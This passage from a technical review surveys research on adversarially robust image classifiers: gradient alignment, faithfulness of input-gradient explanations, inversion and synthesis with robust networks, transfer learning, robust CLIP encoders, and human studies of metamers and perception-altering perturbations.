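where $f_t$ is the score for class $t$ and $g(x,t)$ is a direction that should make $x$ look more like that class. The cosine is 1 when the two directions agree, so the second term penalizes only the gradient's direction, not its length. λ sets the weight of this penalty.

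They obtained the target directions in several ways. The simplest pointed from the image toward one arbitrary training image of class $t$, or toward the average of all images in that class. A more principled version used a diffusion model that can take a class label into account. By Bayes' rule,

$$\nabla_x \log p(t\,|\,x) = \nabla_x \log p(x\,|\,t) - \nabla_x \log p(x),$$

so subtracting the score without a label from the score for class $t$ gives the change that most increases the probability of that class. Ganz and colleagues used a medium amount of noise, because too little gives directions without visible meaning and too much gives directions unrelated to the image.

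They first checked by eye that large attacks on the trained networks added features of the target class. They then measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Toward one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
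| Toward the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Diffusion model's directions | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Gradient training therefore produced substantial robustness, but it reduced standard accuracy more than adversarial training did. It compared best in settings where adversarial training performs poorly. On STL, which has only 5,000 labelled training images, the diffusion version reached 74.8% standard and 66.0% ℓ2 robust accuracy, compared with 55.0% and 46.0% for ℓ2 adversarial training. For a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the figures were 85.8% and 61.0%, compared with 72.8% and 43.0% for adversarial training.

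Giving the gradient term more weight increased the visible alignment and robustness. The term also helped networks that were already robust. Adding it to TRADES raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.5% to 45.8% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and standard accuracy from 83.0% to 84.6%.

These results show that constraining gradients can make a network robust, but they do not show that the gradients must be meaningful to people. Pointing every gradient for "dog" at one arbitrary dog picture gave nearly the same ℓ2 robustness as using the class average. A score whose gradient always points toward a fixed picture depends only on the distance to that picture, so it cannot rely on fine patterns, whatever the picture shows. The diffusion model learned from noisy images, so the directions it provides may also pass on some tolerance of noise. Training toward smooth but meaningless directions would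 help to separate these explanations.

### Whether a clear gradient is a faithful explanation

Researchers often use input gradients to explain a network's decision, assuming that the pixels with the largest gradients mattered most. A gradient that traces the object can look like a better explanation without being one. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods for producing cleaner maps gave similar results even after the team had randomized the network's weights, so those maps cannot reveal much about what the network learned.

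*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 demonstration by Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret that a standard classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. This is possible because a classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its class scores. Adding the same function of the image to every score changes the gradients of the scores but no prediction. The same is true of robust classifiers, so their class-score gradients are not automatically trustworthy. The gradient of the loss is safer because it depends only on the probabilities.

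Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption directly. They ranked the pixels of every image by the size of a network's gradient. They then made one dataset that kept only the top $k$ percent of pixels and another that kept only the bottom $k$ percent, with all other pixels set to zero. Finally, they trained a new network on each dataset and computed

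$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy with top } k\% - \text{accuracy with bottom } k\%.$$

A random ranking would score zero on average. Robust networks scored above zero on all four datasets, and larger training budgets raised the score. Standard networks did well on house numbers but mostly no better than a random ranking on FashionMNIST's clothing pictures. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the standard ResNets scored below zero when $k$ was under 40, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful for classification than those with the smallest.

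DiffROAR measures how much information the remaining pixels give a new network, which may differ from what the original network used. If the highest-ranked pixels trace the object, the new network might also recognize the outline of the mask. Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which the informative pixels are known. Each BlockMNIST image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a meaningless square pattern in the other, with the digit placed at the top or bottom at random. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the meaningless half rarely changed a prediction. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted both halves, while those of the robust networks highlighted only the digit.

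Shah and colleagues attribute this to feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where informative features appear in other images. When they put the digit at the top of every image, the standard networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

A simplified version shows how leakage can arise and how robustness can stop it. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label (+1 or −1), and all the others are zero. A classifier that adds up the first five numbers is always right, but its gradient is equally large at all five positions, although four of them are empty. Shah and colleagues prove that a very wide network with one hidden layer can end up with the same pattern. An attacker who changes every number by 0.35 can shift the sum by 1.75 and reverse the answer. A robust classifier could instead count only the part of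 each number that exceeds 0.35 in size. The attacker can then reduce the signal's contribution from 0.65 to 0.30 but cannot make the empty positions count. This classifier's gradient is zero everywhere except at the signal. Shah and colleagues observed the same in networks trained against this attack.

The first classifier's gradient is still accurate, because changing the empty positions would alter its output. The gradient shows which changes would affect the answer, but people tend to read it as showing which parts of the image produced the answer. These can be very different in a standard network, and robust training brings them closer together.

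Even a correct gradient can be unstable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarizes attacks in which nearly invisible perturbations greatly alter a network's gradient map but barely change its prediction. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) links more stable maps to training that ends in flatter regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. It presents this as a less compute-intensive alternative to adversarial training for large models. A stable map is not necessarily faithful to the network, and tests of faithfulness can disagree. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that tests that randomize a network and tests that cover parts of an image rank explanation methods inconsistently.

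Ilyas and colleagues argue that if a standard network relies on patterns people can't interpret, as they claim, then a method that makes its explanations look sensible must be hiding some of what the network uses. They conclude that the network has to be trained differently for its explanations to be both meaningful and faithful.

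## What robust networks represent internally

A ResNet-50 represents a photograph as 2,048 numbers. If these numbers described what people see, two pictures with nearly the same numbers should look alike. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) tested whether such pictures look alike.

### Recovering an image from its representation

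The test uses the same matching procedure that produced the robustified training images in the 2019 experiments. Gradient descent changes a source image, either a photograph or random noise, until its representation matches that of a target image. Here it ran for 10,000 steps. The ℓ2 limit of 1,000 let the pixels change almost freely, since it is more than twice the distance between an all-black and an all-white image.

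Engstrom and colleagues compared a standard and a robust ResNet-50, both trained on Restricted ImageNet. The robust network, trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, had 92.4% standard accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the standard network. For each network, they altered a source image to bring its representation close to that of a target image. With the standard network, the altered image usually still looked like the source, even though its representation nearly matched the target's. With the robust network, it resembled the target, though not exactly. Networks trained on all of ImageNet gave similar results.

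The two-coordinate Gaussian model from the discussion of input gradients shows how this can happen. Let the representation be a single number, the classifier's weighted sum, and let the source and target be the two class means, (−1, −0.1) and (1, 0.1). Gradient descent moves the source along the weights until the sums agree:

| Classifier | Weights | Image after matching | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
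| Standard | (1, 10) | (−0.96, 0.30) | 0.40 |
| Robust | (1, 0.24) | (0.94, 0.36) | 1.99 |

A small change to the second coordinate brings the standard classifier's sum to the target value, while the first coordinate, where the classes differ most, hardly changes. The robust classifier gives the second coordinate little weight, so the first has to change for the sum to reach the target.

To check this in real networks, Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the image could move from the source. The standard network's representation came close to the target's within a small distance. The robust network's representation came close only when the limit was much larger than the training budget of 3. Adversarial training explains some resistance inside that budget, but it does not directly constrain the network outside it. Even when the limit was too tight for a good match, the image took on visible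 features of the target.

Inversion also worked for structured random patterns and for photographs from ImageNet classes absent from the network's training data, so the representation contains more information than is needed to tell the nine training classes apart. Engstrom and colleagues then averaged the representations of two photographs in varying proportions and inverted the results. The pictures changed gradually from one subject to the other, without the double-exposure effect that averaging pixels produces.

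Gradient descent finds only one matching image from each starting point. Several starting points gave similar pictures, but a search for matches that look different might still succeed. This is a real possibility because Salvatore and colleagues found that even very robust networks confidently classify a huge variety of unnatural images. Engstrom and colleagues also judged resemblance by eye, whereas later studies showed such matched images, called metamers, to human observers.

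### Visualizing and editing single units

Each number in the representation is the activation of one unit. To see what a unit responds to, Engstrom and colleagues start from an image $x_0$ and raise that activation:

$$x' = x_0 + \arg\max_{\delta} R(x_0+\delta)_i.$$

Here $R(x)_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ for an image $x$. For a standard network, the optimized image often looks like the starting image or contains patterns that mean nothing to people. For the robust network, it contained recognizable features, such as stripes or red limbs. Optimizing for the same unit produced the same feature from different photographs and from noise. The test photographs that activated the unit most strongly also contained that feature, which suggests that it was not an artifact of the optimization.

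Earlier methods got clearer pictures from standard networks by constraining the search. Some shift or rotate the image at random during the optimization, some smooth the gradients, and others allow only images that a generative model can produce. These constraints make it hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the network and how much from the constraint. Suppose a unit responds both to a dog's outline and to a faint pixel pattern. A smoothing constraint would remove the pattern and leave the dog. A reader would then conclude that the unit detects only dogs, although an attacker could activate it with the pattern alone.

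Engstrom and colleagues used no such constraints, so their pictures depend only on the network and the starting image. Adversarial training imposes a similar preference for visible features, but it does so by changing what the network computes, before any picture is made. The pictures can therefore be faithful to the robust network, but they are not evidence about what a standard network uses.

Engstrom and colleagues also edited photographs by increasing the activation of a single unit. They stopped the optimization as soon as that unit was more active than every other. One such edit added stripes to an object and left the rest of the picture recognizable. Some of their examples used randomly chosen units, but they did not measure what share of all units had a recognizable meaning.

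### Generating and repairing images

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) generated images by raising class scores instead of the activations of single units. For each class, they fitted a normal distribution to the training images, sampled a blurry starting image from it, and used PGD to raise the class score. On ImageNet, they ran PGD for 60 steps with an ℓ2 budget of 40.

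They measured quality with the Inception Score. The score is high if a separate classifier, Inception, confidently assigns each generated image to a class and the images cover many classes. The comparison included two generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. One of them, BigGAN, was the leading GAN at the time.

| Source of images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
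|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 11.2 | 331.9 |
| BigGAN | 9.2 | 233.1 |
| WGAN-GP | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 |

The robust classifier had a better Inception Score than BigGAN on ImageNet, although it classified only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The score probably overstates the quality of its images. Santurkar and colleagues point out that these images are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer between networks and so tend to make Inception confident. The robust classifier did much worse than BigGAN (36.0 against 7.4) on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower values being better. The two models' ImageNet images also differed in size, and BigGAN's Inception Score was only 166.5 when it generated smaller images.

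The same classifier can fill in a missing patch, a task called inpainting. If $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, PGD minimizes

$$L(x', y) + \lambda \left\| (x - x') \odot (1-m) \right\|_2,$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching pixels. The first term adds features of the class $y$ and the second penalizes changes outside the patch. The method needs the class label, though the classifier can usually predict it from the damaged picture. Many reconstructions looked close to the originals. Some failures were plausible pictures that differed from the original, and others were plainly wrong. Santurkar and colleagues gave no score for this task.

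For super-resolution, they enlarged a small picture, then adjusted it to raise its class score while keeping it close to the enlarged version. On Restricted ImageNet, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of pixel accuracy, was 21.53, compared with 21.30 for bicubic interpolation, a standard way to enlarge images. This difference corresponds to only about 5% less squared error. The pictures looked much sharper around the main object, but the added detail may suit the class without matching the original image.

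The features a classifier adds to an image also depend on what it had to learn. Santurkar and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget to train a network whose only task was to tell horses from zebras. It seemed to associate horses with blue sky, so turning a zebra into a horse did not work as expected. A network that is robust to small perturbations can still use the background. Later work suggests that image synthesis doesn't require strong robustness. *MAGIC* (2022) used a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained with a small budget to keep its accuracy high.

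### Transfer to new tasks

Transfer learning adapts a network trained on one large dataset to another task. Networks that are more accurate on ImageNet usually transfer better, so robust networks might be expected to do worse. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared them with standard networks on twelve image collections. In the fixed-feature version they left the network unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its representations. In the full-network version they continued training all the weights. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

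| Dataset | Fixed, standard | Fixed, robust | Full, standard | Full, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 38.5 | 44.2 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 48.4 | 50.8 | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.0 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 95.7 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.9 | 85.2 | 86.5 | 87.9 |
| Cars | 44.5 | 51.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
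| DTD (textures) | 70.3 | 70.4 | 76.1 | 77.1 |
| Flowers | 91.8 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| Food | 65.7 | 69.3 | 88.6 | 89.1 |
| Pets | 91.9 | 92.1 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.0 | 58.8 | 63.9 | 65.0 |

With fixed features, robust networks did better than standard ones on every dataset, by 21 points on CIFAR-100 but by less than half a point on textures, flowers and pets. After full retraining, robust networks had a statistically clear advantage on eight datasets, with no clear difference on the other four. The best robust networks were also a better starting point than the standard one for locating and outlining objects in photographs.

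These figures compare the best standard network with the best robust network over several values of ε, which gives robust networks more chances to score well. Salman and colleagues chose ε with one set of random seeds and measured accuracy with another, so lucky runs do not explain the difference. In practice, anyone using a robust network would still have to find a suitable ε for each task.

The best ε was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for the other datasets. Salman and colleagues suspected that image resolution explained the gap. Enlarging a CIFAR image from 32 to 224 pixels per side turns each pixel into a 7 × 7 block, which makes the ℓ2 distance between any two images seven times as large. Differences between classes then easily exceed ε, whereas telling two bird species apart may depend on details that a network trained with a large ε learns to ignore.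 When they shrank all twelve datasets to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged them again, accuracy varied with ε much as it did for CIFAR. They think this result supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

It also suggests that the largest gains, on enlarged CIFAR images, may arise simply because robust networks rely less on fine detail. Those images have none, and standard networks partly depend on it.

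Among equally robust networks, more accurate ones tend to transfer better. Across six architectures trained with ε = 3, ImageNet accuracy predicted CIFAR-10 accuracy after transfer better than it did for standard networks ($R^2$ of 0.97 against 0.79). At the same ImageNet accuracy, robust networks transferred better than standard ones. In one architecture, adversarial training lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% but raised CIFAR-10 accuracy after transfer from 96.1% to 97.3%. Networks trained to ignore texture transferred less well than robust ones on every dataset compared, so insensitivity to texture alone probably doesn't explain the benefit.

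*Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues, 2020) found large gains from adversarial pretraining when the new task had few examples. With 100 training images, pretraining with an ℓ2 budget of 3 raised accuracy from 34.3% to 51.8% on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, and from 23.5% to 37.9% on house numbers. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose only from 8.0% to 8.5%. The gains were largest for digits and characters, which look least like ImageNet photographs.

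### Robust encoders and judgements of similarity

Many newer systems use an image encoder trained on something other than class labels. CLIP learned from images and their captions, and gives an image and a matching caption similar representations, or embeddings. DINO learned from images alone. The cosine similarity between two images' embeddings can be used to estimate how similar the images look. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) studied how robust training affects that estimate.

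They fine-tuned existing encoders on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. One method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match attacked images with the names of their classes. The other, FARE, uses no labels. It minimizes

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\| \phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x+\delta) \right\|_2^2,$$

so that an attacked image keeps roughly the embedding that the original encoder $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ gave the unmodified one.

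The tests measure how often the encoder agrees with people about which of two images is more similar to a reference image. NIGHTS contains synthetic images that differ in properties such as pose, colour and number of objects. BAPPS contains small, distorted patches of photographs. The attack changes the reference image by up to 4/255.

| Encoder | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
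|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, standard | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| CLIP, TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
| DINO, standard | 90.2% | 1.1% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| DINO, FARE | 90.9% | 72.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |

Robust training made CLIP encoders agree more with people even on unmodified images, where it usually lowers performance. It still reduced the same encoders' classification accuracy. FARE doesn't use class labels, so they can't explain its gain in agreement. Croce and colleagues suggest that robust training suppresses features without visible meaning, which gives visually meaningful features more influence on the distance between images.

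Further training on human judgements from NIGHTS removed the robust encoders' advantage on that dataset. The standard CLIP encoder then reached 95.4%, FARE 95.3% and TeCoA 95.0%. A standard encoder therefore already contains the information needed to predict these judgements, and robust training mainly changes how much weight that information has by default. Agreeing with human judgements on NIGHTS doesn't guarantee that an encoder measures similarity well in general. When the FARE encoder was used to recognize pornographic images by finding the most similar labelled image, the additional training lowered its accuracy from 92.2% to 85.0%.

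Croce and colleagues repeated the inversion experiment with CLIP, starting from a noisy grey image. Inverting the standard encoder produced noise, while inverting the robust ones produced recognizable pictures, sometimes including small text, from an embedding of only 640 numbers. Different starting points mostly produced shifted or mirrored versions of the same scene. They also searched for images whose embeddings were similar to a caption's, which produced famous paintings and people that CLIP had memorized. The pictures made from captions were less realistic than those made from image embeddings.

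Other recent work on robust encoders mostly measures resistance to attack. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) tested encoders inside LLaVA, which connects an image encoder to a language model. Under attacks of size 8/255, LLaVA failed almost completely with the original CLIP encoder. With the new method's encoder, it answered 1.4 percentage points more questions correctly than with FARE's. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) criticizes existing adversarial fine-tuning for departing too far from CLIP's original data and training objective. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) makes CLIP's text encoder robust as well, and expresses the hope that this will make later models more interpretable.

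### Whether the features are easier to interpret

Clear pictures of units can give a false sense of understanding. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues asked people to describe features of six vision transformers, none of them adversarially trained, and to click where each feature would respond in a new photograph. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but located them less accurately than any other model's.

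*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann et al., 2023) tested nine models, including a standard and a robust ResNet-50. Participants saw images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. The raw scores are hard to compare between models. When Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with nearly uninformative ones, people still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a standard ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, compared with 50% for guessing. Correcting for these baseline scores reversed the ranking of the two models. A comparison of robust and standard networks would need the same correction.

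Counting features doesn't require human judgement, but it answers a narrower question. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) supports the idea that superposition falls as a side effect of dropping non-robust features. It reports that the dropped features had interfered with others more than the remaining ones did. Gorton and Lewis point out that if robustness requires less superposition, the network can represent less.

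In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) measured the effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model. He trained two copies further on the same text, one with PGD attacks on the vectors that represent its input words. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed this robust copy's activations with 2.65% less error than the standard copy's. On a task in which the model must work out which of two named people receives something, 1,196 autoencoder features were active in the robust copy and 1,612 in the standard one. Both copies got over 99% of the task's sentences right.

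Elimadi then looked for the circuit behind this behaviour, meaning the connections inside the model that suffice to reproduce it. He kept the highest-ranked connections, gave the rest the values they would have if the two names were swapped, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name remained. Out of 32,491 connections, the two copies needed:

| Share of the preference reproduced | Standard | Robust |
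|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust copy has the smaller circuit only when the circuit must reproduce the model almost completely. The counts are coarse because Elimadi tested a limited set of circuit sizes, but the same advantage appeared at 90% and 95% in other robust copies and with a second body of training text. A smaller circuit has fewer connections to examine, but its features may still be hard for people to understand.

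## Tests with human observers

Researchers had mostly judged by eye whether pictures made with robust networks look meaningful. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues instead asked people to name such pictures. The pictures were model metamers, synthetic images that give a model nearly the same activations as a natural image. The term comes from perception research, where metamers are physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that people cannot tell apart.

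### Naming a network's metamers

Feather and colleagues made metamers by starting from random noise and applying the kind of matching procedure that Engstrom and colleagues had used to invert representations. They made separate metamers for successive stages of each network, rather than matching only the representation just before the output. They kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the original photograph and the two pictures' activations matched far better than those of two random training images.

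In the networks Feather and colleagues tested, each stage receives only the output of earlier stages, so two images that produce the same activations at one stage also produce the same activations at every later stage. Such images are called metamers of the network. If a network ignores only what human vision also ignores when naming objects, people should be able to name the object in a metamer generated from a photograph. The researchers did not require the metamer to look identical to the photograph, because people can notice differences that are irrelevant to naming the object. A model that fails this test cannot be a full account of how people recognize objects, but passing proves little, since a model that copied its input would pass perfectly.

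Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then picked one of 16 categories, such as "dog" or "truck". Random guessing would be correct about 6% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people classified 89% of natural images correctly.

For most networks, people could easily recognize metamers from the early stages, which closely resembled the original photographs. Their accuracy fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the last ones. All ten standard vision networks in the main experiments showed this decline, including five trained on much larger datasets. Many of the metamers from the late stages looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern.

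Feather and colleagues found the same with hearing. They made metamers of two-second speech clips for two networks trained to recognize words, and asked people to pick the word in the middle of each clip from a list of 793. Metamers from the networks' late stages sounded like noise, and few people could identify the words.

Class labels and the tendency of standard networks to rely on texture more than shape turned out not to be major causes of unrecognizable late metamers. Networks trained without labels had them too, and training on images with altered textures, which reduces the reliance on texture, made no difference.

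### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training made the metamers of both ResNet-50 and AlexNet much easier to recognize. The effect was large compared with the variation between participants (partial η² above 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1). Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect, so noisy training images alone don't explain the benefit.

Metamers from the late stages of robust networks were still harder to name than photographs. Having people choose between 16 categories also makes these metamers seem more recognizable than they are, because people can often pick the right category for a badly distorted picture.

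Since the metamers of robust networks look less like noise, Feather and colleagues tested whether favoring smooth images in the search for a standard AlexNet's metamers would have the same effect as adversarial training. People recognized the smoother metamers more often, but not as often as those of an adversarially trained network.

In the hearing networks, training against attacks on the sound wave helped in four of five comparisons, and training against attacks on the cochleagram, a representation of sound modelled on the inner ear, helped considerably more. An ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit on changes to the raw input may therefore poorly match the differences that matter to a listener.

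Across 26 vision models, more robust models tended to have more recognizable metamers (rank correlation 0.73), but this mostly reflects the difference between adversarially trained models and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One filters out fine detail before reducing an image's resolution, which prevents false patterns from appearing. The other begins with a stage modelled on the primate visual cortex. People recognized the first network's metamers far more often, mainly those from the middle stages.

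A network can be robust without having recognizable metamers, or the reverse, because the two properties concern opposite errors. A network that lacks robustness responds to changes that people ignore, while one with unrecognizable metamers fails to respond to changes that people find important. Adversarial training directly penalizes only the first error.

### Failures specific to each model

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Other networks usually failed to recognize metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50, but did better with those from robust networks. In both vision and hearing, the rate at which people recognized the metamers from a given stage correlated closely with the rate at which other networks did.

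The remaining failures are therefore largely specific to each model. If all networks ignored the same differences between images, they would recognize one another's metamers even when people could not. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these peculiarities. Adversarial perturbations, by contrast, often transfer between networks, which Ilyas and colleagues attributed to networks learning the same non-robust features. Networks can evidently respond to many of the same features and still differ in what they ignore.

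People might have individual peculiarities of the same kind. Nobody can compute a person's metamers by gradient descent, because that would require access to the activity and connections of the person's brain. *MAME* explores metamers with feedback from human observers instead. Feather and colleagues reply that changes in training and design greatly reduced the peculiarities of their networks, so a recognition system need not have them. This shows that the networks can improve, but not how large the equivalent effect is in people.

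### Moving people from one category to another

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used robust networks to change what people see in a photograph. They altered photographs by running PGD on ResNet-50 networks and showed the results to people for 200 milliseconds. Participants then chose among nine categories, including "dog", "bird" and "crab".

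The main ℓ2 budget for changing an image was 30, ten times the budget used to train the most effective network. Each image had 150,528 values between 0 and 1. A change of this size, spread evenly, would shift each value by about 20 of the 255 brightness steps, which is perceptible. But it is small compared with the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs, and random changes of this size do not affect how people categorize a picture.

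In the first experiment, the attack only had to move the network away from the correct category. With changes from a network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. Changes of the same length from a standard network hardly affected people's answers. Networks trained at budgets of 1 and 10 were less effective than the one trained at 3.

In the second experiment, the attack targeted a chosen category, and people picked that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Gaziv and colleagues compared this with blending the photograph with a real picture of the target category, within the same budget. Blending had no measurable effect at a budget of 30. People's choices of the target first rose above 10% at a budget of about 47 with blending, compared with 9 with the robust network.

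The method also worked on pictures unlike those in the network's training set:

| Starting image | Share of answers naming the chosen category |
|---|---|
| Photographs from Restricted ImageNet | 60% |
| Photographs of the same categories from elsewhere | 51% |
| Arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

The score for noise overstates the quality of those pictures, because many were unconvincing and people still had to pick one of nine categories. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference with photographs, so the effect does not depend on seeing them only briefly.

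Gaziv and colleagues call these nearby images "wormholes" between human categories. If most people now see a bird where there was a dog, they may not be deceived, because the picture may have become a picture of a bird, as with the altered horse that Bartoldson and colleagues found among attacked CIFAR-10 images. On this reading, the experiment shows that a robust network can redraw a picture with unusually small changes. That is still strong evidence that the network uses features that matter to people, because neither a standard network nor blending could do the same.

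The match between robust networks and people is incomplete, since people needed changes about twice as large as a second robust network did to be affected equally often. Reznik and colleagues add that changes can carry over to people even if a network's categories only partly match a person's. On images optimized to make robust models disagree, the models predicted people's answers at about chance. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) reports that similar image changes can also control recorded neurons in monkeys.

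### Teaching people to recognize categories

The same technique can make a picture look more like what it already shows. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used PGD to raise a robust network's score for the correct class. When people saw animal photographs for 17 milliseconds, they named 75% of the originals correctly and 84% of the versions enhanced with an ℓ2 budget of 20. Three ordinary methods of adjusting contrast and lighting had no significant effect, although they changed the pixels more.

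The network's score for the correct class also helps predict which unmodified photographs people will find difficult. When a photograph that a person named correctly was paired with one that a person got wrong, the score was higher for the correctly named photograph in 72% of pairs. The score predicted difficulty better than earlier measures did.

L-WISE combines both uses to teach unfamiliar categories. Learners tried to classify 128 images and received the correct answer after each one. They began with easy, strongly enhanced images. The images became harder and the enhancement weaker over the first six of eight blocks, and the last two blocks used ordinary images. Learners then took a final test without feedback, on randomly chosen, unmodified images they had not seen.

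L-WISE raised test accuracy from 47% to 60% for four species of moth and shortened training from 14.0 to 11.1 minutes. For four kinds of skin lesion, it raised accuracy from 38% to 47% and shortened training from 13.5 to 10.5 minutes. Guessing would score 25% on both tasks. Talbot and colleagues report each accuracy gain as a percentage of the control group's margin above guessing, which gives 58% for moths, 72% for skin lesions and 33% for a third task with colon tissue.

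To see which part of the method helped, they tested each separately, with the images either in order of difficulty or shuffled:

| Training images | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Random, unmodified | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced, with the enhancement fading | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced, shuffled | 53% | 39% |
| Selected, from easy to hard | 49% | 44% |
| Selected, shuffled | 58% | 45% |
| Both methods (L-WISE) | 60% | 47% |

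Enhancing images worked better when the enhancement faded over time, while selecting easier images worked at least as well when the images were shown in random order. The full method was faster than the better version of either part alone, but not significantly more accurate. Selecting easier images, without altering them, can therefore provide much of the gain in accuracy.

Enhancement alone is the stronger test of the network's features. People who trained on enhanced images did better on unmodified ones, so the enhancement must have drawn attention to features that occur in real moths and lesions, or removed distracting ones. For example, one species of moth has a distinctive dot on each wing, which the network enlarged.

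The network's enhanced images can also give learners a misleadingly narrow idea of a category. Strong enhancement made benign moles look like smooth, uniform blobs, which emphasized a real difference from melanoma but hid how varied moles are. The skin dataset consists mainly of images of pale skin, and Talbot and colleagues warn that learners could pick up this bias. They also warn that the method needs more study before anyone uses it in medical training.

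### Ordinary adversarial examples at a glance

The perturbations from standard networks that did not change the responses of Gaziv and colleagues' participants may still have a weak effect on people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, looked for such an effect by making the task hard. They showed 38 participants an image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast patterns, and asked them to choose between two categories, such as "cat" and "dog".

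The researchers designed the perturbations to be as likely as possible to transfer to people. Each perturbation had to fool ten networks at once, and a blurring step in front of each network imitated the loss of detail away from the centre of human vision. The ℓ∞ limit was 32/255, which is four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 and large enough for people to notice the changes.

As a control, the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. Flipping keeps the perturbation's size and texture but breaks its relation to the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more errors with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. Of the 35 participants who sorted cats and dogs, 22 did worse with the upright versions.

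Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues report an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, probably based on the same data, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They put the increase in error at 4 to 9 percentage points. They also note that an upright perturbation may cover important parts of the object, while a flipped one falls elsewhere. When people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rates were still 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones, so this covering could explain part of the original result.

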